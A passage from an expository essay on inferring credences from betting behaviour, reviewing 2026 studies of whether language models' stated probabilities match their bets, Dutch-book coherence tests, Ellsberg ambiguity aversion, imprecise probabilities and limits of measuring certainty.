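| 100 | 0.01 to 1 | 99% |

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty up to 100, but the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence stayed the same as the penalty rose. The mismatch was worst on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The figures below are for this exam at penalties of 10 or more. The last column, calculated from their reported averages, shows how far stated confidence typically was from the threshold when the decision was on the wrong side of it.

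| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Typical distance when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | 46 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | 21 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 14 points |
| Qwen3-Next (reasoning) | 94% | 49% | 5 points |

GPT-5 nano's bets badly contradicted its stated probabilities, since it answered questions where it gave itself roughly even chances but needed to be more than 90 per cent sure. Qwen3-Next usually missed the threshold by a few percentage points, but even a small error in probability can lead to a large loss. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers with 94 per cent confidence has an expected loss of about five points per question.

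Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence to decide which of its answers to count. Every model's score improved on this exam. GPT-5 nano's average, scaled to make different penalties comparable, rose from −0.69 to just below zero. Its stated confidence therefore contained useful information that it hadn't used when deciding whether to answer. Even so, all ten models scored below zero at the high penalties, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The remaining losses came from overconfidence, which no rule for using the stated confidence could fix.

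The evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues used 128 questions from this exam at each penalty, and the OpenAI and Google models they tested were mainly the small, fast versions available by the end of 2025.

### What an action reveals about a stated probability

Both experiments relied on an assumption about the model's objective. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, which Yamin, Tang and colleagues released in February 2026, avoids this assumption by using the true outcomes. If a stated probability reflects all the model's information about an outcome, someone who has that probability should not be able to predict the outcome any better by also learning what the model did.

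Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease. In separate conversations, it decides to diagnose 100 of them and to rule the disease out in the other 100. Later tests find the disease in 45 of the patients it diagnosed and 15 of the rest. The stated probability is calibrated, because 60 of the 200 patients have the disease. But the disease is three times as common among the patients the model diagnosed, so the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

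A model can pass this test even if it treats equally likely cases differently for no reason. If it had chosen the 100 patients at random, about 30 in each group would have had the disease. The test also works regardless of how the model weighs false alarms against missed cases.

Yamin and Tang's group measure the size of a failure by predicting the outcome twice, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. In the example, the first prediction is 0.30 for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.21. The second is 0.45 for the diagnosed patients and 0.15 for the others, which reduces the error by 11 per cent, to about 0.19.

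A model could pass by stating random numbers and acting at random, so the group also checks that it acts more often as its stated probability rises. This check has to be adapted when there are three possible actions, because a doctor may defer more often as the probability goes from 5 to 20 per cent and less often as it goes from 20 to 60. Each action therefore gets a number for how much better it is when the disease is present than when it is absent, such as 0 for ruling the disease out, 0.4 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it. The average of these numbers over the model's choices must never fall as the stated probability rises. The experimenter doesn't have to know the right numbers, because a computer searches for any set that fits.

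In diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, the models' actions carried information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities lacked. This gap was relatively small for the strongest models, and rounding could explain some of it. A model that reports both 0.27 and 0.33 as 0.3, but diagnoses more of the patients at 0.33, would show a gap even though its decisions never contradicted its belief.

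### Sixteen questions about one belief

A stated probability is only one expression of a belief and can be noisy, so in September 2026 Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief from many answers at once. Wilder had also worked on the February tests.

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the medical cases, the model read a short patient profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man without diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it read the materials from a survey experiment and judged which of two groups would give the higher average answer.

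Nine models answered 16 questions about each case, writing out their reasoning first. Three questions asked for a probability, one as a number, one as a choice between ranges, and one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 covered four decisions, one for each of the odds 2, 4, 9 and 19 to 1. Each decision was presented in three equivalent forms, as a bet at those odds, as the matching probability threshold, and as the matching ratio of how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

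They then assumed that each case has a single hidden belief, *z*, behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance that the model acts is

1 / (1 + (*T* / *Z*)ᵏ).

*Z* is *z*/(1 − *z*), and *T* is the same ratio for the belief at which the model acts half the time. This is the S-shaped curve from the Vienna example with belief in place of odds. For a 4 to 1 bet with a threshold of 0.2 and *k* = 3, a model would accept 8 per cent of the time if its belief were 0.1 and 83 per cent of the time if its belief were 0.3.

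The test is demanding because it uses a simple curve, in which a higher belief must always make action more likely. If the curves could take any shape, one number could encode any pattern of answers, and a good fit would show nothing. Smolin and Wilder also tried more flexible curves and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

To test the idea, they fitted the curves on some cases and predicted answers in others. For each new case, they inferred the model's belief from its answers to the three probability questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable.

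In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder held back an entire form of question. For example, they fitted the curves on thresholds and error costs, then predicted bets. They also fitted the curves on two domains and predicted the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but got considerably worse for the others. An observer can therefore predict a strong model's bets from its other answers without having seen it bet.

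For the best models, the single stated probability achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This is useful for experimenters who can ask only one question per case. However, the result only covers how well the probabilities rank the cases, so it doesn't show whether their scale is right.

The thresholds show whether a model's bets match its stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder tied the scale of the hidden belief to the stated probability, so the threshold for a bet is the probability a model states when it is on the point of accepting. For a 4 to 1 bet, this should be 20 per cent. Weaker models often had higher thresholds than their stated probabilities implied, a mismatch that GPT-5.6 Terra largely avoided. Suppose a weaker model starts to accept 4 to 1 bets only when it states 35 per cent. Ramsey's formula would put its credence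 at 20 per cent, 15 points below the stated figure. Smolin and Wilder's data cannot show whether the bet or the stated probability is wrong, because the stated probability sets the scale.

The bets also covered a limited range, since each offered at least twice what it risked and all were on the claim being true. The prompt asked whether the model would recommend accepting the bet, so a model might have been giving cautious advice to someone else. Llama 3.1 70B gave a full set of readable answers in only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases.

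### Whether a belief belongs to the model or to one run of it

Everyone who uses a language model gets the same network but a different conversation. A belief could belong to the network, to a single run with its own text, or to a character the network plays in many runs. Smolin and Wilder approach this question by looking at which answers resemble each other.

In the experiment with repeated reasoning, which used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the piece of reasoning a model was continuing accounted for about half of the variance in its answers to a case. That share would be zero if beliefs belonged entirely to the network and 100% if they belonged entirely to the run. If the answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences in reasoning alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.

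In a larger version of the experiment, models answered all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Beliefs inferred from one run predicted the same model's answers in another run fairly well. They usually predicted answers from the original run better, sometimes much better.

These results suggest that the network roughly determines what a model believes about a case, and that reasoning in a particular run then shifts that belief. Comparing a probability from one conversation with a bet from another therefore understates how well the two match. This could explain part of the mismatch that Pal and colleagues found, but not the RiskEval results, because the models there gave their confidence and their decision in the same reply. Smolin and Wilder tested only two models in this way, neither among the strongest in their study.

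### Trading against stated probabilities

A model's stated probabilities can also conflict with each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such conflicts by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them. The models placed no bets. A program bought and sold tickets priced at the models' stated probabilities and searched for the best Dutch book, the set of trades with the largest guaranteed profit.

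The claims were about stock prices. A model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and gave probabilities for the next day's return. Andrews and Sarkar divided the possible returns into four ranges, with borders at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and they used a separate conversation for each event.

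In one case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the last, but they add up to 0.7833. The trader buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. If the return is between −1 and 1, the trader collects a third of a dollar on one narrow range and pays the same amount on the wide one. Otherwise nobody pays anything. Either way, the trader keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or 1.1 cents for each dollar of tickets traded.

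This profit equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent. Adding 0.011 to the probability of each narrow range and subtracting 0.011 from that of the wide one makes them agree, and no set of smaller changes would. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the profit and the smallest correction are always equal.

Among 15 models, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent. Betting against it yielded an average guaranteed profit of 0.2 cents per dollar over 100 combinations of stock and date. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 20 cents. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents of the profit per dollar. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

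Most of the experiments on wording used GPT-OSS-120B. Its incoherence increased when Andrews and Sarkar added claims that linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt mentioned that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. Such remarks about the user could multiply the profit by about ten. Averaging five answers hardly helped, because 95 per cent of the model's answers were identical in all five runs. But the profit nearly vanished when a single prompt asked for all 14 probabilities, because the model could make them consistent once it had all the claims together.

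A model's stated probabilities can be coherent even if its bets do not match them. A model could give every range a probability of 25 per cent, add these up correctly for the combined events, and still accept bets at random. The calculation of the trader's profit also assumes that the model would both buy and sell bets at its stated probabilities, but no model was asked to do this. The study therefore shows how far stated probabilities are from a consistent set of prices, but not whether any model would accept the losing trades.

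Sun and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, examine the link between probabilities and decisions more directly. They specify the utilities and know the correct probabilities, so they can check whether a bad decision came from a wrong probability or from a failure to act on the right one. They found that training improved reported probabilities and decisions largely separately. Their models had about eight billion parameters, so this result fits Smolin and Wilder's account of weak models.

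### Why the results disagree

Wang and colleagues found that models barely respond to the stakes, while Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models respond almost exactly as instructed. Both studies asked models to weigh a stated gain against a stated loss, but they used different models, types of claim, wording and odds.

Model strength is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the studies' results. Smolin and Wilder gave all nine models the same prompts, and agreement rose with general capability. Wang and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models. But both studies tested DeepSeek V3.2, and its decisions in RiskEval matched its confidence only 18 per cent of the time at high penalties. For a version that reasoned before answering, the figure was 12 per cent. These percentages are a poor guide to model strength, however, because a model that always answers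 will seem more consistent the more confidence it states. RiskEval's measure therefore favours models that overstate their confidence over those that report it accurately.

The type of claim may matter as well. In RiskEval, models bet on their own answers, and declining a bet meant leaving a question unanswered. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a habit of always answering because training and the usual rankings reward correct answers. In Smolin and Wilder's study, a model could decline a bet on a patient and still do everything the prompt asked. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that an ordinary question-and-answer test cannot compare belief with action, since the answer serves as both. RiskEval adds only one separate action, abstaining, which a habit of always answering would suppress.

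One experiment suggests that the habit affects answering more than betting on an answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its own answer and chose whether to pass it on to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Its confidence was more closely related to this choice than to whether the answer was correct. Models can therefore act on their confidence in their own answers, at least when the decision is a separate step. The type of claim also can't explain the wrong-sided bets that Pal and colleagues found, because those bets were about events in the world.

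RiskEval's wording also favoured answering. Its prompt instructed models to provide their best answer, and to abstain they had to write a special word instead. Smolin and Wilder listed accepting and declining as two equal options. The weaker models they tested responded differently to equivalent forms of the same decision, which shows that wording can shift a threshold. But Wang and colleagues also tried instructing models to use their confidence and abstain when it was too low, and this changed almost nothing. That prompt still included the request for a best answer, so they did not test the effect of removing it.

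Finally, the odds in the two studies hardly overlap. Smolin and Wilder's bets break even at probabilities between 5 and 33 per cent. The failures in RiskEval appeared at penalties of 10 or more, where a model has to be at least 91 per cent sure to break even. At penalties of 5 or less, the models' decisions mostly matched their confidence. GPT-5.6 Terra might also accept bad bets at 0.05 to 1, and the models in RiskEval might have handled a 4 to 1 bet on a patient reasonably well.

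An experiment could separate these explanations by offering one set of models the same bets, at odds of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.05 to 1, on three types of claim: a patient's diagnosis, an answer the model has already given, and an answer it has yet to give. If strong models failed only on answers they had yet to give, the habit of answering would explain the failures. If they failed at 0.05 to 1 on every type of claim, the close agreement that Smolin and Wilder found would hold only for bets that risk little to win a lot.

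## When the evidence is thin

Suppose Anna has two coins. She has tossed one a thousand times and got 500 heads. Nobody has tossed the other, which is slightly bent, and she can't tell which side the bend favours. Her credence that the next toss will land heads may well be 1/2 for both coins. If so, her lowest acceptable odds are 1 to 1 for both, and Ramsey's formula gives the same number whether a thousand tosses support the belief or none do.

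A credence measured this way doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes called this the weight of the evidence and distinguished it from the probability of the conclusion. Relevant new evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. In his example, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds them in unknown proportions. He thought the probability of drawing a white ball was 1/2 for both urns, but with more weight for the urn whose contents are known.

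The difference in weight affects how much new evidence changes Anna's credences. Suppose she began by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, her credence in heads on the next toss should be (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a rule due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the untossed coin lands heads ten times in a row, her credence rises from 50 to 92 per cent, while the same ten heads raise her credence for the tested coin from 50 to 50.5 per cent. Her lowest acceptable odds fall to 0.09 to 1 for the untossed coin and 0.98 to 1 for the tested coin. An experimenter can therefore detect a difference in weight by measuring an agent's odds before and after showing it the same new evidence about each coin.

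A bet on a different claim can also show that Anna has more evidence about one coin than the other. By Laplace's rule, her credence that the next ten tosses will all land heads is 1/11 for the untossed coin and about 1/980 for the tested one. She should accept odds of 10 to 1 on ten heads with the untossed coin, but require about 980 to 1 with the tested coin. So Anna's credences do reflect the difference in evidence, even though a bet on a single toss doesn't reveal it.

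### Two prices instead of one

Anna may also have no single price for a bet on the bent coin. A cautious agent might want at least 3 to 1 to bet on a claim *p* and at least 1.5 to 1 to bet against it. Its implied credences are then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25, in *p* and 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.40, in the negation. These add up to only 0.65, so a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit by selling the agent both bets.

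This agent will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if *p* is true. It will also pay up to 40 cents for a ticket against *p*, which amounts to selling a ticket on *p* for 60 cents. At prices between 25 and 60 cents, it neither buys nor sells. The statisticians Cedric Smith (1961) and Peter Walley (1991) built theories of probability on such pairs of prices. The lower probability of *p* is the highest price the agent will pay for the ticket, here 0.25. The upper probability is the lowest price at which it will sell the ticket, here 0.60, and equals 1 minus the lower probability of the negation.

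Ramsey's question about the lowest odds an agent will accept measures only the agent's lower probability. An experimenter who asked this agent only about *p* would record a credence of 0.25, while one who asked only about the negation would record 0.40 and infer a credence of 0.60 in *p*.

Walley also proposed a rule for narrowing such an interval as evidence accumulates. In one version, the lower probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses is *h*/(*n* + 2), and the upper probability is (*h* + 2)/(*n* + 2).

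| Tosses | Heads | Lower and upper probability | Lowest acceptable odds on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 1 | None |
| 10 | 5 | 0.417 and 0.583 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.490 and 0.510 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.499 and 0.501 | 1.004 to 1 |

The agent is only becoming more willing to bet. Exactly half of the tosses landed heads throughout, but someone who applied Ramsey's formula to the last column would wrongly conclude that the agent was becoming more confident in heads.

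The 2 in Walley's rule limits how firm the agent's starting opinions can be. The two ends of the interval are the credences of agents who began with opposite opinions about the coin, each held as firmly as if two tosses supported it. If the agent allowed for starting opinions of any firmness, some would outweigh any record of tosses, and the interval would always run from 0 to 1. Anyone who uses intervals therefore has to set a limit, and the evidence about the coin doesn't determine it.

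### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people make choices that no single credence can explain. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) describes his experiment with two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and the unknown urn holds black and white balls in any proportion. A person first chooses which urn to draw a ball from when a black ball pays 100 euros, and then chooses again when a white ball pays 100 euros.

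Many people choose the known urn both times. Let *q* be their credence that a ball from the unknown urn is black. If they prefer the known urn when betting on black, *q* must be less than 1/2, and if they also prefer it when betting on white, 1 − *q* must be less than 1/2. No value of *q* satisfies both conditions. As in a reference lottery, neither the value of the prize nor a dislike of betting affects the result. The argument needs both colours, because someone who chose the known urn only for black might have a credence of 0.4 in black.

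*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) presents a three-colour version with a single urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A person may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference implies a credence in black below 1/3, and the second implies a credence in yellow below 1/3, but those two credences must add up to 2/3. The paper treats this ambiguity aversion as sensible, since the person chooses the bet with the known chance each time.

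People can be averse to ambiguity without thinking either colour more likely in the urn whose mix is unknown. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, writing in 1985 that most people are indifferent between the two colours within each urn. For both urns, these people's best estimate of the chance of drawing either colour is 0.5, but they have little confidence in that estimate for the unknown mix.

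Ambiguity aversion is common but far from universal. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* cites a review of 39 experiments in which a median of 59 per cent of participants were averse to ambiguity. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets. One asset had a known 1/3 chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportions. On average, the participants were mildly averse to ambiguity. A theory of ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 43 per cent of them, and a single set of probabilities better explained those of 45 per cent.

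Even the typical Ellsberg choice may have a cause other than ambiguity aversion. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants made a similar choice just as often, although the classical theories of ambiguity aversion rule it out because another option is better whatever happens. Some people may follow a rule of thumb such as "take the known chance" even when it leaves them worse off.

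### The dispute over sharp credences

Philosophers call a credence sharp if it is a single number. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti built sharpness into his method of measurement by requiring an agent to name one price for a ticket and then buy or sell at that price, whichever an opponent chose. Pawitan and Holmes gave language models much the same task. Under de Finetti's rule, the cautious agent cannot answer "25 cents to buy and 60 to sell". The rule always produces a single number, but this doesn't show that the agent had that number in mind before being asked.

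The decision theorist Howard Raiffa defended sharp credences with a coin. Suppose a person who is offered a bet on the unknown urn may choose the colour. They can toss a fair coin, betting on black if it lands heads and on white if it lands tails. Whatever the share *q* of black balls, the chance of winning is

½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*) = ½.

A bet on the unknown urn now has a known 50 per cent chance of winning, so the person has no reason to pay more to bet on the known urn. This argument works only if the person can bet on either colour for the same prize.

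Adam Elga's "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010) uses two bets, offered one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. An agent with a sharp credence will always want at least one, since A is favourable at any credence below 0.6 and B at any above 0.4. An agent with a lower probability of 0.1 and an upper probability of 0.8 may turn down both. Elga argues that no rational agent would do that if it knew both bets were coming and cared only about money.

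A defender of intervals could add a rule that the agent must take B if it has refused A. Elga replies that refusing A changes neither what B pays nor the agent's opinion of the claim, so it shouldn't affect the decision about B. This objection is a serious problem for a general theory of rational choice, but it matters less for measuring a language model. If each offer starts a new conversation, neither conversation includes the other bet, so refusing both doesn't show a failure to plan.

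Isaac Levi, Walley and James Joyce disagreed. Levi distinguished an agent whose credence is hard to measure from one that has no single credence. Helzner (2026) explains in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that Levi's theory allows two acceptable options to be incomparable instead of equally good. A small change in price can distinguish these cases. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.40 is indifferent at 40 cents, so it will buy the ticket at 39 cents and sell it at 41. The cautious agent neither buys nor sells at any of these prices.

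Walley considers declining a bet the reasonable response when an agent knows too little to favour either side. Joyce added that a sharp credence can imply far more than the evidence supports. If Anna treats every possible bias of an untossed coin as equally likely, her credence that 100 tosses will give fewer than 17 heads is exactly 17/101. She must then consider this outcome 1/606 more probable than rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubted that ignorance about a coin could justify such a precise comparison. His objection has force, but it also applies to intervals, because thin evidence doesn't justify endpoints of exactly 0.25 and 0.60 any better.

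The Belgian statistician Philippe Smets separated belief from betting altogether. In his theory, an agent can commit part of its belief to *p*, part to the negation, and leave the rest uncommitted. For the cautious agent, these parts could be 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35. When the agent has to bet, it divides the uncommitted part equally between the two possibilities, which gives *p* a betting probability of

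0.25 + 0.35/2 = 0.425.

According to Smets, the figure of 0.425 comes from the need to decide and is not part of the agent's belief. An agent with 0.40 committed to *p*, 0.55 to its negation and only 0.05 uncommitted would arrive at the same number. So a method that forces the agent to choose a side cannot distinguish a well-supported belief from a poorly supported one. A method that lets the agent decline can distinguish them, provided the experimenter offers bets both on *p* and against it.

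An experimenter does not have to settle whether rational credences are sharp, because the cautious agent has two prices either way and reporting only 0.25 would be wrong. It remains unclear whether the gap between the two prices comes from the agent's belief or from its attitude to betting.

### Finding the cause of a gap

To test for a dislike of betting, the experimenter can repeat the offers with a known 50 per cent chance, such as drawing one of tickets 1 to 50 from 100. Suppose the cautious agent wants 1.5 to 1 to bet on these tickets and 1.5 to 1 to bet against them. It behaves as if losing a point mattered 1.5 times as much as winning one. At its lowest odds *b*\*, its credence *c* then satisfies *c* × *b*\* = 1.5 × (1 − *c*), so

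*c* = 1.5 / (1.5 + *b*\*).

The agent's odds of 3 to 1 on *p* now imply a credence of 0.33 in *p* instead of 0.25, and its odds of 1.5 to 1 against *p* imply a credence of 0.50 in not-*p* instead of 0.40. The corrected interval for *p* runs from 0.33 to 0.50, about half as wide as before. If the agent had accepted even odds on the tickets, the interval would not have narrowed.

Random variation produces a different pattern. If a model's credence shifts between 0.30 and 0.55 depending on its reasoning in each run, its answers will be inconsistent and its acceptance curve shallow. But the odds at which it accepts half the time, measured separately for bets on and against the claim, will still imply credences that add up to about 1. The experimenter has to repeat each offer many times to see this. In the Vienna example, 80 answers gave a credence with a margin of error of about 0.055. With 80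 answers on each side, the margin on the total is about 0.08, so a smaller difference from 1 could be due to chance.

| Cause | Bets on a known 50 per cent chance | Effect of more evidence about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | No gap | The gap narrows |
| Dislike of betting | A gap | The gap remains |
| Random variation | Inconsistent answers, but no systematic gap | The answers may remain inconsistent |

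Recent models respond differently enough to gambles with known probabilities that each needs its own baseline. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when a gamble and a sure amount had the same expected value, GPT-5.2 chose the gamble 28 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 32 per cent of the time. When the gamble had the higher expected value, GPT-5.2 accepted it 99 per cent of the time, so its reluctance mainly affected ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down about one in six of these gambles.

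In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered four newer models a choice between a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, repeating each offer 50 times. They then estimated the sure amount that each model valued equally with the gamble. The standard deviation of this estimate was 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude's estimate therefore varied the most, although the paper describes Claude as the more stable model. On a ticket that pays one dollar, these standard deviations equal 1.6 cents for Claude and less than 0.2 cents for the others, so random variation alone would hardly explain a wide gap in any of them.

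Layout had a larger effect on Claude. Its estimate moved by 1.46 tokens, or 7 cents on a one-dollar ticket, depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. The other three models' estimates did not move. An experimenter who used one layout for bets on a claim and another for bets against it could create a gap between Claude's answers on the two sides that was unrelated to the evidence.

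An experimenter also should not measure one side of a bet from choices and the other from prices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two other models tended to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

Asking for buying and selling prices also causes problems. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked small open models for the most they would pay for items such as a mug and the least they would accept for them. Qwen3-4B would pay $7.89 on average but sell for $5.17, and every other model tested also gave lower selling prices than buying prices. If a model priced tickets this way, its lower probability would be above its upper probability, and a trader could profit by selling it tickets and buying them back. Offering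 bets on and against the claim avoids the words "buy" and "sell", which the model may associate with fair prices or getting rid of unwanted things.

### Unknown urns and language models

In January 2026, Tak and colleagues also tested these models on a version of Ellsberg's urns. The known urn held 25 red and 25 black balls. The unknown urn held 50 balls in a ratio the prompt did not specify. Drawing a red ball from the chosen urn won a prize, such as $30. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, which Tak and colleagues describe as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show.

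The experiment does not establish that the model is averse to ambiguity. Only red balls won, so a model with a credence of 0.49 in drawing red from the unknown urn should choose the known urn every time, even without any such aversion. Ambiguity aversion is still a plausible explanation, because nothing in the prompt favours black, but a second question with black as the winning colour would have tested it. Choosing the known urn nearly every time shows a consistent preference, but that preference could still be very weak. The usual human figure of about 60 per cent is the share of people who choose the known urn, so it cannot be compared with the share of runs in which one model does.

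A dislike of betting cannot explain the result, because both options were bets. When the chances were known, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely. Two other findings make the preference harder to interpret. The version of Olmo3-7B trained to follow instructions mostly chose according to the order in which the urns appeared, which made it seem to have no preference between them. In Qwen3-4B and the reasoning version of Olmo3-7B, the preference for the known urn weakened when Tak and colleagues altered the models' internal activity in a direction associated with sadness. The evidence about the urns had not changed, so something besides evidence must affect how strong the preference is.

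*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) offered bets on both colours to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which were leading models in 2023 and 2024. All four chose the known urn for red and again for black in each of 100 runs, a pattern that no single credence can explain. The known urn came first in both questions, so a habit of choosing the first option would produce the same answers. But a general habit is unlikely, because all four models always chose the second option in the opening question of another experiment in the study. The prompt closely follows Ellsberg's experiment, so the models may have learned the typical human answer from descriptions of it. Bets on less familiar claims would test that explanation.

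*From Insurance to Urns* points out that using Ellsberg's urns is not enough to test for ambiguity aversion. Helzner gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choices between such urns, but he measured how closely they maximised expected utility. His analysis assumes that the model has a single probability for each outcome, so it cannot detect a range of probabilities. It also could not separate the models' beliefs from their utilities with a realistic number of choices.

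In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, GPT models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 stated probabilities close to what the evidence supported, but irrelevant cues changed their investment recommendations, so a model's bets can change when its evidence has not. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared how models chose between gambles when the chances were stated and when the models had only a record of past outcomes. Reasoning models, unlike conversational models, behaved similarly in both cases. The reasoning models may have judged the records well, or they may have treated the frequency in each record as the exact chance, however short the record was.

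Varying the length of the record would help to decide between these explanations. An experimenter could show a model no draws from an unknown urn, then 10 draws, then 1,000, with half of the draws red. Each time, the model would choose between betting on red from the unknown urn and betting on red from a known urn of 100 balls. The experimenter would vary the number of red balls in the known urn to find where the model switches, then do the same for black. If the model switched at 35 winning balls for both colours, its lower probability of red would be 0.35 and its upper probability 0.65. By Walley's rule, the interval between them should be 0.17 wide after 10 draws and 0.002 wide after 1,000. If the width stayed the same, the model would be avoiding the unknown urn for some reason other than thin evidence.

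The strongest models may show no gap even without any draws. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the latest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, treat a choice as a purely numerical problem and maximise expected value. Such a model might put the chance of red at 1/2 and treat the two urns as equal. But every gamble in the study had a known chance of 50 per cent, so we can't tell from the results what these models do when the chance isn't given.

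## Probabilities of exactly zero or one

Suppose Anna is completely certain that her birthday is in March. Her credence is 1, so her expected gain from a bet that wins *G* if she is right and loses *L* if she is wrong is 1 × *G* − 0 × *L* = *G*. The possible loss doesn't affect the result, so she should risk her home to win a cent, and should not mind risking it to win nothing. If her credence in a claim is 0, her expected gain from betting on it is −*L* however large the prize, so she should refuse the bet at any odds.

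Ramsey wrote that his definition of degree of belief "only applies to partial belief and does not include certain beliefs". His reason was that someone with a credence of 1 in *p* is indifferent between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that gives the same outcome if *p* is true and anything at all if *p* is false. He calculated a credence from how much better the winning outcome has to be to make up for the losing one, but someone who is certain of *p* doesn't need anything to make up for the losing outcome.

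In theory, a single exact tie would show that a credence is 1. Suppose Anna finds a holiday exactly as good as a gamble that gives her the holiday if her birthday is in March and takes her home if it is not. Then her credence that her birthday is in March must be 1. But an experimenter cannot tell an exact tie from a preference too slight to affect her choice.

Extreme stakes do little to distinguish a credence of 1 from one just below it. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) discusses an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which anyone with a credence of 1 in a claim should agree, for a penny, to be tortured if the claim is false. Easwaran objects that the example also counts against credences just below 1. If torture were as bad as losing a billion pennies, someone whose credence was one ten-billionth below 1 would expect to lose only a tenth of a penny, and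 should still agree. Most people would refuse, but Easwaran attributes this to risk aversion, so their refusal doesn't show that they doubt the claim.

### What a list of odds can establish

An experimenter's ladder of odds has to stop somewhere, so it gives only a limit at each end.

| Answer | What it shows about the credence |
|---|---|
| Accepts 0.01 to 1 | At least 99.0% |
| Accepts 0.001 to 1 | At least 99.9% |
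| Refuses 1,000 to 1 | Below about 1 in 1,000 |
| Refuses 1,000,000 to 1 | Below about 1 in a million |

These limits assume that the agent values every point equally, even when it could win a million of them. An agent that owns 100 points and values them by Bernoulli's logarithmic rule would gain ln(10,001), or 9.21, in utility by winning a million points and lose 0.01005 by losing one. It should refuse the bet at a million to 1 whenever its credence is below 0.01005/(9.21 + 0.01005), which is about 1 in 900. An experimenter who concluded from a refusal that the agent's credence was below one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

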